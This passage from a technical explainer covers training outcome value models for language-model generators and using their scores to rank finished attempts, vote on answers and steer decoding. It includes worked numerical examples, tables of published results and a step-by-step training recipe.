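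Agent transcripts also contain text from tools. *KARL* multiplies each token's loss by a mask that is 1 if the agent wrote the token and 0 otherwise. The value model still reads the tool output, but its predictions there don't count toward the loss. One search on BrowseComp-Plus can return 20 passages averaging about 480 tokens each, or about 9,600 tokens. If the agent wrote 400 tokens around that search, an unmasked loss would put 96% of its weight on the retrieved documents. The mask puts all the weight on the agent's text, where the system will later need scores.

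### An alternative to one label on every token

Hu and colleagues object to giving every token the same target. They argue that this ignores how much different tokens contribute, and propose a loss that compares only the average score with the target R:

L = ((1/T) Σ v_t − R)²

With the aggregate loss, individual scores can differ as long as their average is right. In the team's tests, networks trained with the usual loss gave nearly the same score to every token after the first few. When a nonsense phrase was inserted in the middle of a response, networks trained with the aggregate loss lowered their scores there much more sharply. They also steered better. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average quality score on a safety benchmark, as measured by a separate reward model, was 16.25 with the aggregate loss and 12.99 with the usual one.

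The theoretical objection is weaker than these results, because the score that minimizes the usual loss is still each prefix's own success rate. The aggregate loss does not guarantee this. For example, an attempt might have two tokens, with a 0.5 chance of success after the first and a certain outcome after the second. The true values are 0.5 and then 1 or 0, which give an aggregate loss of 0.0625 either way. Scores of 0.5 and then 1.5 or −0.5 give a loss of zero, so training pushes the second score outside the 0-to-1 range of probabilities.

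The experiments also differ from the setting of an outcome value model because they used graded scores from a reward model as targets and took responses from many language models instead of one frozen generator. Near-uniform scores are still a warning sign, and engineers can check for them by plotting scores along held-out attempts. The aggregate loss may be useful for finding weak passages, but the scores it produces should not be read as chances of success.

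### Where the published recipes disagree

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained outcome-based scorers for competition mathematics, largely following the 2021 method but changing some settings.

| Recipe | Loss | Passes through the data | Dropout | Added language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Squared error | 1 | None by default; 20% in separate tests | Yes |
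| Lightman and colleagues | Largely as in 2021 | 1 | None | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Three-class cross-entropy | 5 | 5% | No |

Researchers disagree about which loss to use. Cobbe and colleagues tried cross-entropy in place of squared error and found a negligible difference, which is unsurprising because both losses have the same ideal scores. Wang and colleagues argue that a classification loss leads to better decisions than squared error, but they rely on earlier reinforcement learning research and did not run the comparison themselves.

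Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does, which helps when the score comes from a sigmoid. If a successful attempt is scored at 0.01, cross-entropy pushes the raw output upward with a strength of 0.99, compared with 0.02 for squared error, so training corrects the mistake faster. Guo and colleagues also found that cross-entropy did better on average than two other losses, neither of them squared error, though not in every case. Cross-entropy is a sensible default, but the evidence does not suggest that switching to it will fix a poor value model.

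The added language-modelling loss trains the network to keep predicting text while it learns to predict success. Cobbe and colleagues simply added the two losses and used equal amounts of data for each, which meant repeating the original worked solutions 100 times. Including the language-modelling loss improved the verifier throughout their comparison. Lightman and colleagues omitted it and did not report testing its effect. They started from stronger models, including GPT-4, and had already trained them further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, which may have made the extra loss less useful. They reported that most other settings made little difference within a reasonable range.

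The two teams' findings on dropout conflict less than they seem to. Cobbe's team did not use it in their main experiments either, and it clearly helped only last-token verifiers. Lightman's team trained on every token for a single pass, and Cobbe's 2021 results suggest that dropout would help little in that setting.

### A complete recipe

The following procedure combines the best-supported choices. It assumes that the generator's weights are available and that the value model will score both finished and unfinished attempts.

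1. Fix the generator, its temperature, its tools and its length limit. Sample several attempts per problem and label each with the checker.
2. Set aside some problems for validation, with all their attempts. Splitting attempts at the same problem between training and validation would let the network benefit from memorised answers.
3. Train a linear head on the generator's frozen hidden states as a cheap baseline.
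4. For the main model, copy the generator, or take a smaller language model if running a second large network would cost too much. Replace its vocabulary head with a linear layer and a sigmoid. Use three outputs instead if many attempts hit the length limit.
5. Give the network the whole transcript, and copy the outcome label to every token that the generator wrote. Mask the prompt, any tool output and any prefix from another model.
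6. Train with cross-entropy, either on all the weights or with LoRA. Published learning rates for full-size runs range from 0.00001 in Cobbe's experiments to a peak of 0.0001 in Wang's, so try several.
7. Start with one pass through the data. Continue only while results on the validation problems improve, and add dropout or a language-modelling loss if the network overfits.
8. Save the network at regular intervals and keep the version that best selects correct attempts on the validation problems. Use different problems for the final test. Wang's team chose its version partly by its results on AIME 2024, which was also one of its four test sets.
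9. Group the validation scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its actual success rate. If they differ, use the observed rates to correct the scores.
10. To score a finished attempt, read the output at its last token. For an unfinished one, read the output at the last token the generator has written so far.

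## Ranking finished attempts

After a value model scores several finished attempts at one problem, best-of-N selects the attempt with the highest score. A weighted vote adds up the scores of attempts that reach the same final answer and selects the answer with the highest total. A majority vote ignores the scores and selects the most common final answer.

### Best-of-N and voting

Suppose a generator makes seven attempts at a problem and they end in three different answers:

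| Final answer | Scores of its attempts | Votes | Total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 18 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The plain vote returns 12, the weighted vote 15 and best-of-N 18.

A plain majority vote fails when the generator's most common answer is wrong, and more attempts only make that answer more likely to win. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined 10,000 attempts by Llama 3 8B at each of 128 problems from MATH. At least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems, but the majority vote's accuracy stayed near 43%. Best-of-N can select a right answer that occurs only once, but it can also select a wrong answer because a single attempt was scored too high.

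A weighted vote lies between the two. An answer's total score is proportional to how often it occurs multiplied by its average score. A right answer that occurs in 10% of attempts and averages 0.6 (0.06) beats a wrong one that occurs in 40% and averages 0.1 (0.04). If the wrong answer averaged 0.2 (0.08), it would win.

Two correct patches for the same bug rarely match line for line, so systems that choose among patches usually use best-of-N instead of a vote.

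### Order and calibration

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores within one problem. Suppose a second scorer moves every score in the table halfway to 1, so that 0.2 becomes 0.6 and 0.8 becomes 0.9. The order stays the same, so best-of-N still returns 18. But the totals become 2.3 for 12, 1.65 for 15 and 0.9 for 18, so the weighted vote switches from 15 to 12. Halving every original score would change neither method's answer. A weighted vote therefore needs scores with the right ratios, which calibrated scores have.

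A stopping rule depends on the scores' actual values. Suppose the system samples one attempt at a time and accepts the first that scores at least 0.9. If the scores are calibrated, at most about 10% of the accepted attempts are wrong. With the inflated scores, attempts whose real chance of being right is 0.8 also pass, and the error rate can reach 20%.

Scores that are calibrated over all attempts can still be too high for the attempts the system returns, because choosing the highest score favours attempts that the scorer overrates. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) therefore includes calibration measures computed only on the answers that best-of-N selected.

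### Accuracy within a problem and across problems

Researchers often summarise a scorer's performance by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. If they draw the two attempts from different problems, the AUC can be misleading.

Take one problem that the generator solves 90% of the time and another that it solves 5% of the time, with 100 attempts at each. A scorer recognises which problem it is looking at but cannot judge the work, so it gives 0.9 to every attempt at the first and 0.05 to every attempt at the second. Together the problems have 95 successes and 105 failures, which make 9,975 pairs of a success and a failure:

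- In 8,550 pairs, the success comes from the easy problem and the failure from the hard one, so the success scores higher.
- In 1,375 pairs, both attempts come from the same problem and tie.
- In 50 pairs, the failure comes from the easy problem and scores higher.

The AUC is (8,550 + 1,375/2)/9,975, or about 0.93. Within each problem, all attempts get the same score, so the AUC is 0.5 and best-of-N does no better than picking at random. The scorer is also perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed and 5% of those it scores at 0.05 do. A scorer can therefore be well calibrated and have a high overall AUC without being able to rank attempts at the same problem.

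Published figures often mix the two kinds of accuracy. *UniScale* (2026) cites an AUC of 0.81 as evidence that its scores are useful for selection, measured over 105,840 attempts at 210 questions by 168 system configurations. Some of that accuracy could come from telling easy questions from hard ones, or strong configurations from weak ones. Iyengar separated the two kinds for a scorer of software patches on SWE-bench Verified. The AUC was 0.79 across tasks and 0.75 within them, so most of this scorer's accuracy was useful for ranking. Its average score for a task still correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved that task.

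Engineers can measure ranking by computing the AUC for each problem that has both successes and failures, then averaging the results. A more direct test compares best-of-N selection with random and perfect selection. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for a coding agent and a learned scorer, each with 32 billion parameters. The agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. When the scorer chose among eight attempts, the success rate rose to 29.8%, and perfect selection would have raised it to 37.8%. With 16 attempts, the rates were 32.0% and 42.8%. The scorer achieved about half of the possible gain in both cases. This share is approximate because the team generated the first attempt at temperature 0 and the others at 0.5.

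### A limit that more attempts cannot lift

The simplest scorer to analyse only accepts or rejects each attempt. Let p be the generator's success rate on a problem, t the share of correct attempts that the scorer accepts, and f the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. The system returns a random accepted attempt, or nothing if the scorer rejects them all.

In 1,000 attempts with p = 2%, about 20 are right and 980 wrong. With t = 90% and f = 5%, the scorer accepts 18 right attempts and 49 wrong ones. An accepted attempt is therefore right with probability 18/67, or about 27%. In general the probability is

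pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts, N, does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it likelier that the scorer accepts something, but every accepted attempt has the same chance of being right. Iyengar gives the exact success rate for independent attempts:

S(N) = [pt/s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = pt + (1 − p)f

The first factor is the limit, and the second is the chance that the scorer accepts at least one attempt. The example gives these results:

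| Attempts | At least one is right | The returned attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 26.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 26.9% |

Writing the limit as odds makes it easier to see what would raise it. Accepting an attempt multiplies the odds that it is right by t/f, which is 18 here. On a problem that the generator solves half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1, so the limit is 95%. On the 2% problem, a limit of 90% would require t/f to be 441, so the scorer could accept only about 0.2% of wrong attempts instead of 5%. A scorer can therefore be excellent on moderately hard problems but of little use on problems the generator rarely solves.

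The limit applies to returning one accepted attempt, and a vote among the accepted attempts can do better. If the 49 wrong attempts in the example were spread evenly over ten different answers, each wrong answer would get about five votes and the right answer would get 18. With enough attempts, the vote would almost always be right in that case, but almost always wrong if all the wrong attempts gave the same answer.

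In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and then checked the programs with a much larger test suite. For several weaker models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

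They also found that programs that passed on later attempts were more often wrong. The models solved easy exercises within a few attempts, so the remaining exercises had a low p and therefore a low limit. When the researchers weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When neither wrong programs nor computation carried a penalty, more attempts did not hurt in this way.

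Iyengar later examined 17 models on the same exercises and found that the tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result because strong models write so few wrong programs that most of their programs that pass are still correct.

### Why the highest score can mislead

Value models give graded scores, and as the number of attempts (N) grows, the highest score comes from a more extreme part of the range. Success in picking the top-scoring attempt depends on how often attempts with such scores are correct, and the scorer's average accuracy may be a poor guide to that.

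The following scorer sorts attempts at one problem into three bands, and best-of-N chooses at random within the highest band that occurs. In 1,000 attempts, 200 are right:

| Score band | Attempts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 56 | 7% |
| High | 190 | 143 | 75% |
| Very high | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Perhaps the ten attempts in the top band state a wrong answer with unusual confidence. When best-of-N picks from ten attempts, its choice usually comes from the "high" band and is right 62% of the time, compared with 20% for a single attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one usually falls in the top band, and accuracy drops to 34%. With 1,000, accuracy drops to 10%, which is worse than not using the scorer.

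The AUC within this problem is still 0.82, because AUC is an average over all pairs and ten attempts in 1,000 hardly change it. So a high AUC, even within problems, doesn't guarantee good results at large N. Iyengar proves that, in general, best-of-N accuracy on a problem approaches the share of correct attempts at the very top of the score range as N grows. That share can also be higher than the average among all attempts above a threshold, and then taking the highest-scoring attempt works better than accepting all of them.

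Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how large the damage can be. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over the generator's ordinary attempts. Best-of-N can make an attempt at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the mean squared error over the chosen attempts can be as high as Nε², and the typical error as high as ε√N. For pass/fail outcomes, their bound on the gap between best-of-N and always succeeding becomes, up to constant factors,

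log(1/ε)/(pN) + ε√N

The first term falls with more attempts because at least one is more likely to be right. The second grows, and the researchers construct cases in which the loss grows this way. With ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.1 at four attempts and 0.5 at 100. These are worst cases. If a scorer's errors are not concentrated among its highest scores, its selections can keep improving with many more attempts. The bound also suggests that a better scorer can make use of more attempts, since halving ε raises the best N by a factor of about 1.6, ignoring the logarithm.

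### What experiments found as N grew

This explanation fits the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 attempts in 2021. They suspected that a large enough search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

In later experiments with reasoning models, best-of-N was often worse than choosing the most common answer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sampled up to 128 attempts per problem from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and scored them with a 1.5-billion-parameter network. The network learned to rank right answers above wrong ones in pairs, so its raw scores are not probability estimates. The table gives accuracy in percent with 32 attempts on two AIME contests, the mathematics part of the benchmark LiveBench, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.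 It includes a "pessimistic vote", which penalises rare answers.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Plain vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic vote | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N was less accurate than the plain vote on all three mathematics sets. On AIME its accuracy soon levelled off and then fell as N grew, while both votes that used scores kept improving up to 128 attempts. Scoring takes so little time that even small gains are worthwhile. On one H100 processor, the 32 attempts took about 24 minutes to generate and less than two seconds to score.

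Wang and colleagues, who trained their value model on outcome labels, also found that the weighted vote beat best-of-N at every number of attempts they tried. Their generator, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved 19.4% of problems from four competitions with one attempt. With 256 attempts, a plain vote reached 39.7% and a weighted vote 43.2%, while picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have reached 63.9%. Most of the gain over a single attempt therefore came from the plain vote. Weighting the votes by the value model's scores added 3.5 points on average, with gains on three competitions and a slight loss on the fourth, AIME 2024.

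Whether best-of-N accuracy falls as attempts are added depends on the scorer. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested several scorers with 32, 64 and 128 attempts. On GSM8K, accuracy with a 2-billion-parameter scorer of whole responses fell from 77.9% at 32 attempts to 75.5% at 64 and 73.4% at 128, while accuracy with a 70-billion-parameter scorer of the same kind stayed at about 91%. With the team's own scorer, a judge that writes out its reasoning and can run code, accuracy on MATH problems rose from 73.8% to 79.0%.

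In coding experiments by Pan and colleagues, results stopped improving after four attempts with a 7-billion-parameter scorer but were still improving at eight with a 32-billion-parameter one. Performance also depends on the subject. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak scorers. Choosing the attempt with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with roughly 81% for accept/reject judges. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single call to one of those judges. A scorer that ranks attempts well in one subject may give its highest scores to wrong answers in another, so engineers need to test it on each new task with the number of attempts they intend to use.

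Most of these generators are far weaker than current models. A stronger generator has a higher p on any given problem, which raises the limit on what selection can achieve. But users bring it harder problems, where p is low again and the wrong attempts may look more convincing.

### Remedies and their tests

When answers can coincide, the weighted vote is the easiest remedy. A rare mistake with a very high score counts for little against an answer that many decent attempts share. The pessimistic vote goes further. It gives each answer its average score minus

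α ln N / (n + 1)

where n is the number of attempts that reached the answer and Montgomery and colleagues set α to 0.5. In the seven-attempt example, this gives 0.33 for 15, 0.31 for 18 and −0.04 for 12, so 15 narrowly wins. In the experiments its results were within 0.6 points of the weighted vote's, which makes the simpler method a reasonable default.

Another option is to let only the top-ranked attempts vote. Cobbe and colleagues found that letting the top three to five vote worked best with 100 attempts, while letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200. This keeps out poor attempts while protecting against a single overrated one.

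For patches and other work that can't be chosen by majority vote, Huang and colleagues propose a method that favours high-scoring attempts without always choosing the highest. It scores N attempts and uses the scores to set a cut-off, λ. It then samples new attempts, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and returns the first one accepted. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores, so increasing N doesn't strengthen that preference.

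With the right setting, this method provably comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. On GSM8K, with a ready-made reward model as the scorer, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while the new method levelled off. Engineers still have to tune the setting, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N may do as well.

They can also use a labelled pilot to choose N and the acceptance threshold. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a few attempts at each task in a set to estimate how p, t and f vary, then predicts the success rate of each option and picks the best. On SWE-bench Verified, with up to 16 attempts per task, its choices averaged 0.33 points below the best choice in hindsight, compared with 2.62 points below for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 points below for choosing at random.

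The fixed threshold did badly partly because the right threshold depends on the number of attempts, N. With one attempt, rejecting scores below 0.5 cut the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a good patch that the scorer had rejected. SPLIT used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. SPLIT was less successful at forecasting how best-of-N accuracy would change with N. Its forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for extending a fitted curve.

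If the scorer only accepts or rejects, the system can stop at the first accepted attempt without losing accuracy, because later accepted attempts are no more likely to be right. In a simulation based on programming-contest problems, with public tests as the scorer, Iyengar found that stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

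Adding scorers helps only if it raises t/f, which depends on whether the scorers make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The majority vote accepted slightly more right answers but also more wrong ones, and the system's accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. The majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call, and accuracy with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 points.

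## Steering an attempt before it is finished

Guided decoding uses the value model's scores to steer attempts before they are finished. Published gains usually combine the effect of steering with the effect of ranking the finished attempts, and steering often accounts for a small share of the total.

### The ideal rule

A system that knew the true value of every prefix could steer perfectly. It would choose each next step with a probability proportional to the generator's own probability times the value after that step:

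q(a|s) = π(a|s) V(s + a) / V(s)

Dividing by V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, because V(s) is the average of the values after the next step. In the earlier example, step A gets 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and step B gets 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. Dividing both by 0.16 gives 25% and 75%, compared with 80% and 20% before steering. The steered probabilities equal the shares of A and B among successful rollouts, since 4 of the 16 successes started with A and 12 with B.

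The same match holds for whole attempts. When the rule's probabilities are multiplied over all the steps of an attempt, every value except the first and last cancels. What remains is

(the attempt's probability under the generator) × (outcome label) / p

A failed attempt therefore has probability 0, and every successful one becomes 1/p times as likely. This is exactly the generator's distribution conditioned on success, which you would also get by sampling many attempts and throwing away the failures. It includes any attempts that the checker accepts despite faulty reasoning.

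If the system steers only the first step and leaves the rest to the generator, the success rate is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60, or about 46%, up from 16%. In general, steering one step by this rule raises the chance of success from V(s) to

V(s) + Var / V(s)

where Var is the variance of the value across the generator's possible next steps. In the example it is 0.0484, and 0.0484/0.16 gives the gain of 30 points. If all the likely next steps had the same value, even a perfect value model could not improve the choice.

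Always taking the step with the highest value would do better here, with a success rate of 60%, but it relies more heavily on the scores. Suppose the value model scored A at 0.65 because its training labels came from a weak test suite, as in the earlier example of leaky tests. Always taking the step with the higher score would then mean choosing A every time, for a true success rate of 5%. Under the proportional rule, the model would choose A 81% of the time and succeed in about 15% of attempts, almost as often as without steering.

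### Reweighting each token

Early methods applied this idea to every token. In *FUDGE* (2021), Yang and Klein multiplied the generator's next-token probabilities by a classifier's estimate that the finished text would have a desired property, such as formality. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, used a value model and an exponential weight. As Einbinder and colleagues write it, each token's new probability is proportional to

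π(a|s) exp(λV(s + a))

where λ sets the strength of the steering. At λ = 0 the generator's probabilities stay the same, and as λ grows, the tokens with the highest values take over. This formula gives the best trade-off between a high average value and staying close to the generator's original probabilities, if closeness is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

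The exponential weight depends on the difference between values, while the ideal rule depends on their ratio, so a fixed λ steers weakly on problems where success is rare. In the worked example, λ of about 4.5 gives the ideal odds of 25/75. On a harder problem, where two steps have values of 0.01 and 0.02, the ideal rule doubles the odds of the better step, but the exponential weight with the same λ raises them by less than 5%.

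Both methods need a score for every token they consider, and a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens. The system can avoid scoring them all by drawing a token from the generator, accepting it with a probability equal to its value, and drawing again after a rejection. The accepted tokens follow the ideal rule exactly. Each accepted token takes 1/V(s) draws on average, or about six for the first step of the worked example.

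Einbinder and colleagues use a simpler filter to steer towards safe responses. Their value model is a small network that takes the generator's hidden states as input. At each position, the system draws several tokens and takes the first that scores at least a threshold c. If none does, it takes the highest-scoring one. The filter leaves the generator's relative probabilities unchanged among tokens that pass, which helps preserve its style and helpfulness.

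With the true value, the filter can only raise the chance of a safe response, because it removes the tokens with the lowest values. It also rarely disturbs a response that would have been safe anyway. If a share p of the generator's responses to a prompt is safe, the share of those safe responses whose value ever falls below c is at most

[c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p]

For p = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the limit is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. Raising c to 0.5 would increase it to 25%.

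In one experiment on three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. The exponential weight raised it to 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. The researchers set λ to 0.2, the weakest setting they tried, to make the two methods comparable in strength under their theory, so the result does not show how well the exponential weight can do. Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the training responses and judged the results, so part of the gain may be specific to how that model judges harmlessness.

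### Choosing among blocks

Systems that steer long reasoning usually let the generator write a block of several tokens between choices. A block may be a fixed number of tokens, a line of a solution or one action by an agent. In the simplest method, the system generates several blocks, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. According to Wang and colleagues, Controlled Decoding had already found that this method made better use of extra computation than reweighting tokens.

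Keeping only one block is risky, because a single bad choice affects everything that follows. Beam search keeps several prefixes. Yu and colleagues describe a version with two settings, the number of continuations per round, K, and the number of prefixes to keep, b, called the beam size:

1. Sample K first steps from the prompt.
2. Score each resulting prefix and keep the b with the highest scores.
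3. Sample K/b continuations of each prefix that remains, which gives K new prefixes.
4. Score the new prefixes and again keep the best b.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the remaining attempts are complete or reach a limit on the number of steps.
6. Return the attempt with the highest final score.

With K = 20 and b = 4, each remaining prefix gets five continuations per round. Setting b equal to K turns steering off, because the system drops nothing and only ranks K ordinary attempts. Wang and colleagues call the number of continuations per prefix, K/b, the "beam width", so their preferred width of 2 means keeping half of the prefixes in each round.

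Even a large beam can fill with near-copies, because continuations of the same prefix share its text and its mistakes. Running several smaller searches that never exchange prefixes, then combining their answers, can preserve more variety. Wang and colleagues found that this helped most with large budgets and was never worse than a single search with the same budget, although they report only the best number of parallel searches for each budget.

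#### What a search costs

The generator produces K continuations per round whatever the beam size, so a search produces about as many tokens as K complete attempts. A separate value model must also process all these tokens, up to 16,384 per attempt in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their value model is the same size as the generator, so it does roughly as much arithmetic. They estimate that scoring adds only 0.024% to the arithmetic of their 1.5-billion-parameter generator, but they count just one token for each of the four scores in an attempt.

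The extra time is much smaller than this suggests, because a network can read many tokens at once but must write them one after another. Ranking finished attempts requires the same reading, so steering adds little computation to a system that already ranks them. A small head on the generator's hidden states avoids most of the reading. But steering also causes delays, because the system must score every candidate in a round before choosing which prefixes to keep.

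### How much steering adds to ranking

A fair test of steering compares it with ranking or voting that uses the same value model and the same number of attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent for three studies. In the "unsteered" column, the value model scores only finished attempts.

| Task and generator | Budget | Single attempt | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, Llama 2 7B | 20 | 11.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 |
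| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 20 | 38.6 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 20 | 58.4 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| Four mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 256 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Databricks agent | 17 searches | 59.6 | Not reported | 70.4 |

#### Game of 24 and school problems

In Yu and colleagues' well-known Game of 24 result, steering with a value model raised accuracy from 11% to 78.7% with only 20 paths. Ranking 20 finished attempts with the same model gave 65.3%, so steering contributed about 13 of the 68 points. A majority vote over 100 attempts solved only 11.7%. The gain therefore depended on the value model, mainly on its ability to recognise good finished attempts. With 100 paths, ranking reached 95.3% and steering 98.3%.

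The gain was smaller on GSM8K, where a correct step rarely leads to a dead end. With Mistral 7B and 100 paths, both methods scored 84.7%.

Beam size explains part of the variation. The next table shows results for Llama 2 7B with 20 paths. "Share right" is the percentage of attempts in the final round that were correct, before the system chose one.

| Beam size | Game of 24: accuracy | Game of 24: share right | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: share right |
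|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no steering) | 65.3 | 8.8 | 65.5 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 16.0 | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 36.8 | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| 4 | 78.7 | 46.7 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 61.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| 1 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

In Game of 24, smaller beams steadily raised the share of correct attempts, but accuracy was highest at an intermediate size. A small beam leaves attempts that tend to be right or wrong together, so there is less variety in the final ranking. In GSM8K, keeping a single prefix was clearly worse than not steering at all, including with 50, 80 and 100 paths. The headline results are slightly optimistic because they use whichever beam size turned out best for each budget.

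#### Competition mathematics

Wang and colleagues tested steering on longer reasoning with 120 problems, 30 each from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, a contest organised by Harvard and MIT students. They steered in blocks of 4,096 tokens with a beam width of 2, ran several searches in parallel and finished with a weighted vote. With a budget of 256 attempts, this method solved 45.7% of the problems, compared with 39.7% for a plain majority vote. Steering accounts for 2.5 points of the gain, or about three problems, and the steered weighted vote beat the unsteered one on all four contests.

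A control experiment supports the claim that the value model's intermediate choices mattered. The researchers chose blocks at random, keeping the block size, beam width and number of parallel searches the same, and still used the value model for the final vote. Choosing blocks by value gave higher accuracy at every budget, and mixing random and value-based searches gave accuracy roughly in between.

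One of their examples shows a useful choice between two blocks. The problem asks for the sum of all positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). One block tried numbers up to 10, stopping just before the next solution, 11. It found only n = 1 and began to suspect that there were no others, and the value model scored it at 0.395. The other block showed that n + 2 must divide 39, which gives n = 1, 11 and 37, and it scored 0.998.

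Steering also shortened the responses, from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens on average, so some of the improvement may come from dropping attempts that would have reached the length limit. Steering no longer gave the same benefit when the system returned the single highest-scoring attempt instead of taking a final vote.

#### A search agent

The agent in *KARL* searches a collection of about 100,000 documents. It writes two versions of every search query, progress summary and final answer, and the system uses only the one that the 4-billion-parameter value model scores higher. This doubles the text that the agent writes but not the number of searches it runs. The value model has to score each query before the search is run, without access to the results.

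With 17 such runs and a weighted vote, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 59.6% to 70.4%. More runs also found more of the relevant documents, although the value model had learned only from whether answers were right or wrong. But the main results do not include a weighted vote over unsteered runs, so it is unclear how much of the 10.8-point gain came from choosing between steps and how much from combining 17 answers.

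The Databricks team also tested parallel thinking, which doesn't use a value model. The agent makes several independent attempts, then reads all their final answers and writes its own, searching further if necessary. Accuracy reached 67.5% with 10 attempts and 69.5% with 20. The 20-attempt result differs from that of guided search by 0.9 points, or about two of the 230 test questions. The two methods also used different agents. The one for parallel thinking was trained on two kinds of task and scored 58.5% on its own, so 20 attempts added 11.0 points, about the same gain as guided search.

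Seventeen runs with two versions of every step also require about as much writing as 34 ordinary attempts, whereas parallel thinking used 20 attempts and a short final run. Parallel thinking also works for reports and other answers that cannot be put to a vote. With five attempts at questions about a company's internal notes, the combined answer was better than every individual answer 23.7% of the time, which is impossible when only selecting among them. On this evidence, a value model is not clearly worth training for such an agent if the agent can combine its own answers well.

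### Small errors over many choices

A mistake in ranking finished attempts affects one decision. In steering, each choice determines the text that the language model continues from, so mistakes can accumulate. Suppose one candidate at every choice would ruin the attempt, and the value model avoids it 99% of the time. A 16,384-token attempt steered in blocks of 4,096 tokens has four choices and a 96% chance of avoiding every such candidate. With blocks of 16 tokens, it has 1,024 choices and a chance of about 0.003%.

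Real errors are rarely this damaging, because generators can correct themselves and many choices make little difference. But the example helps explain why Wang and colleagues found that shorter blocks reduced accuracy. They tried sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024, and blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets they tested.

Longer blocks also make the candidates easier to tell apart. The value changes at each step, and because these changes average zero given the text so far, their variances add up over a block. Two blocks of several thousand tokens are therefore likely to differ much more in value than two single tokens. But if a block is as long as the whole attempt, the system detects mistakes too late to save any computation. A good block size balances these effects and depends on how accurate the value model is.

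Keeping the highest-scoring prefixes favours those that the value model overrates, as in best-of-N, but steering then extends these prefixes and selects again. After several rounds, the text may look unlike the ordinary rollouts the value model was trained on, and the scores may become less reliable. Ordinary beam search also cannot go back to a prefix it has dropped, even if the scores of all the remaining ones later fall sharply.

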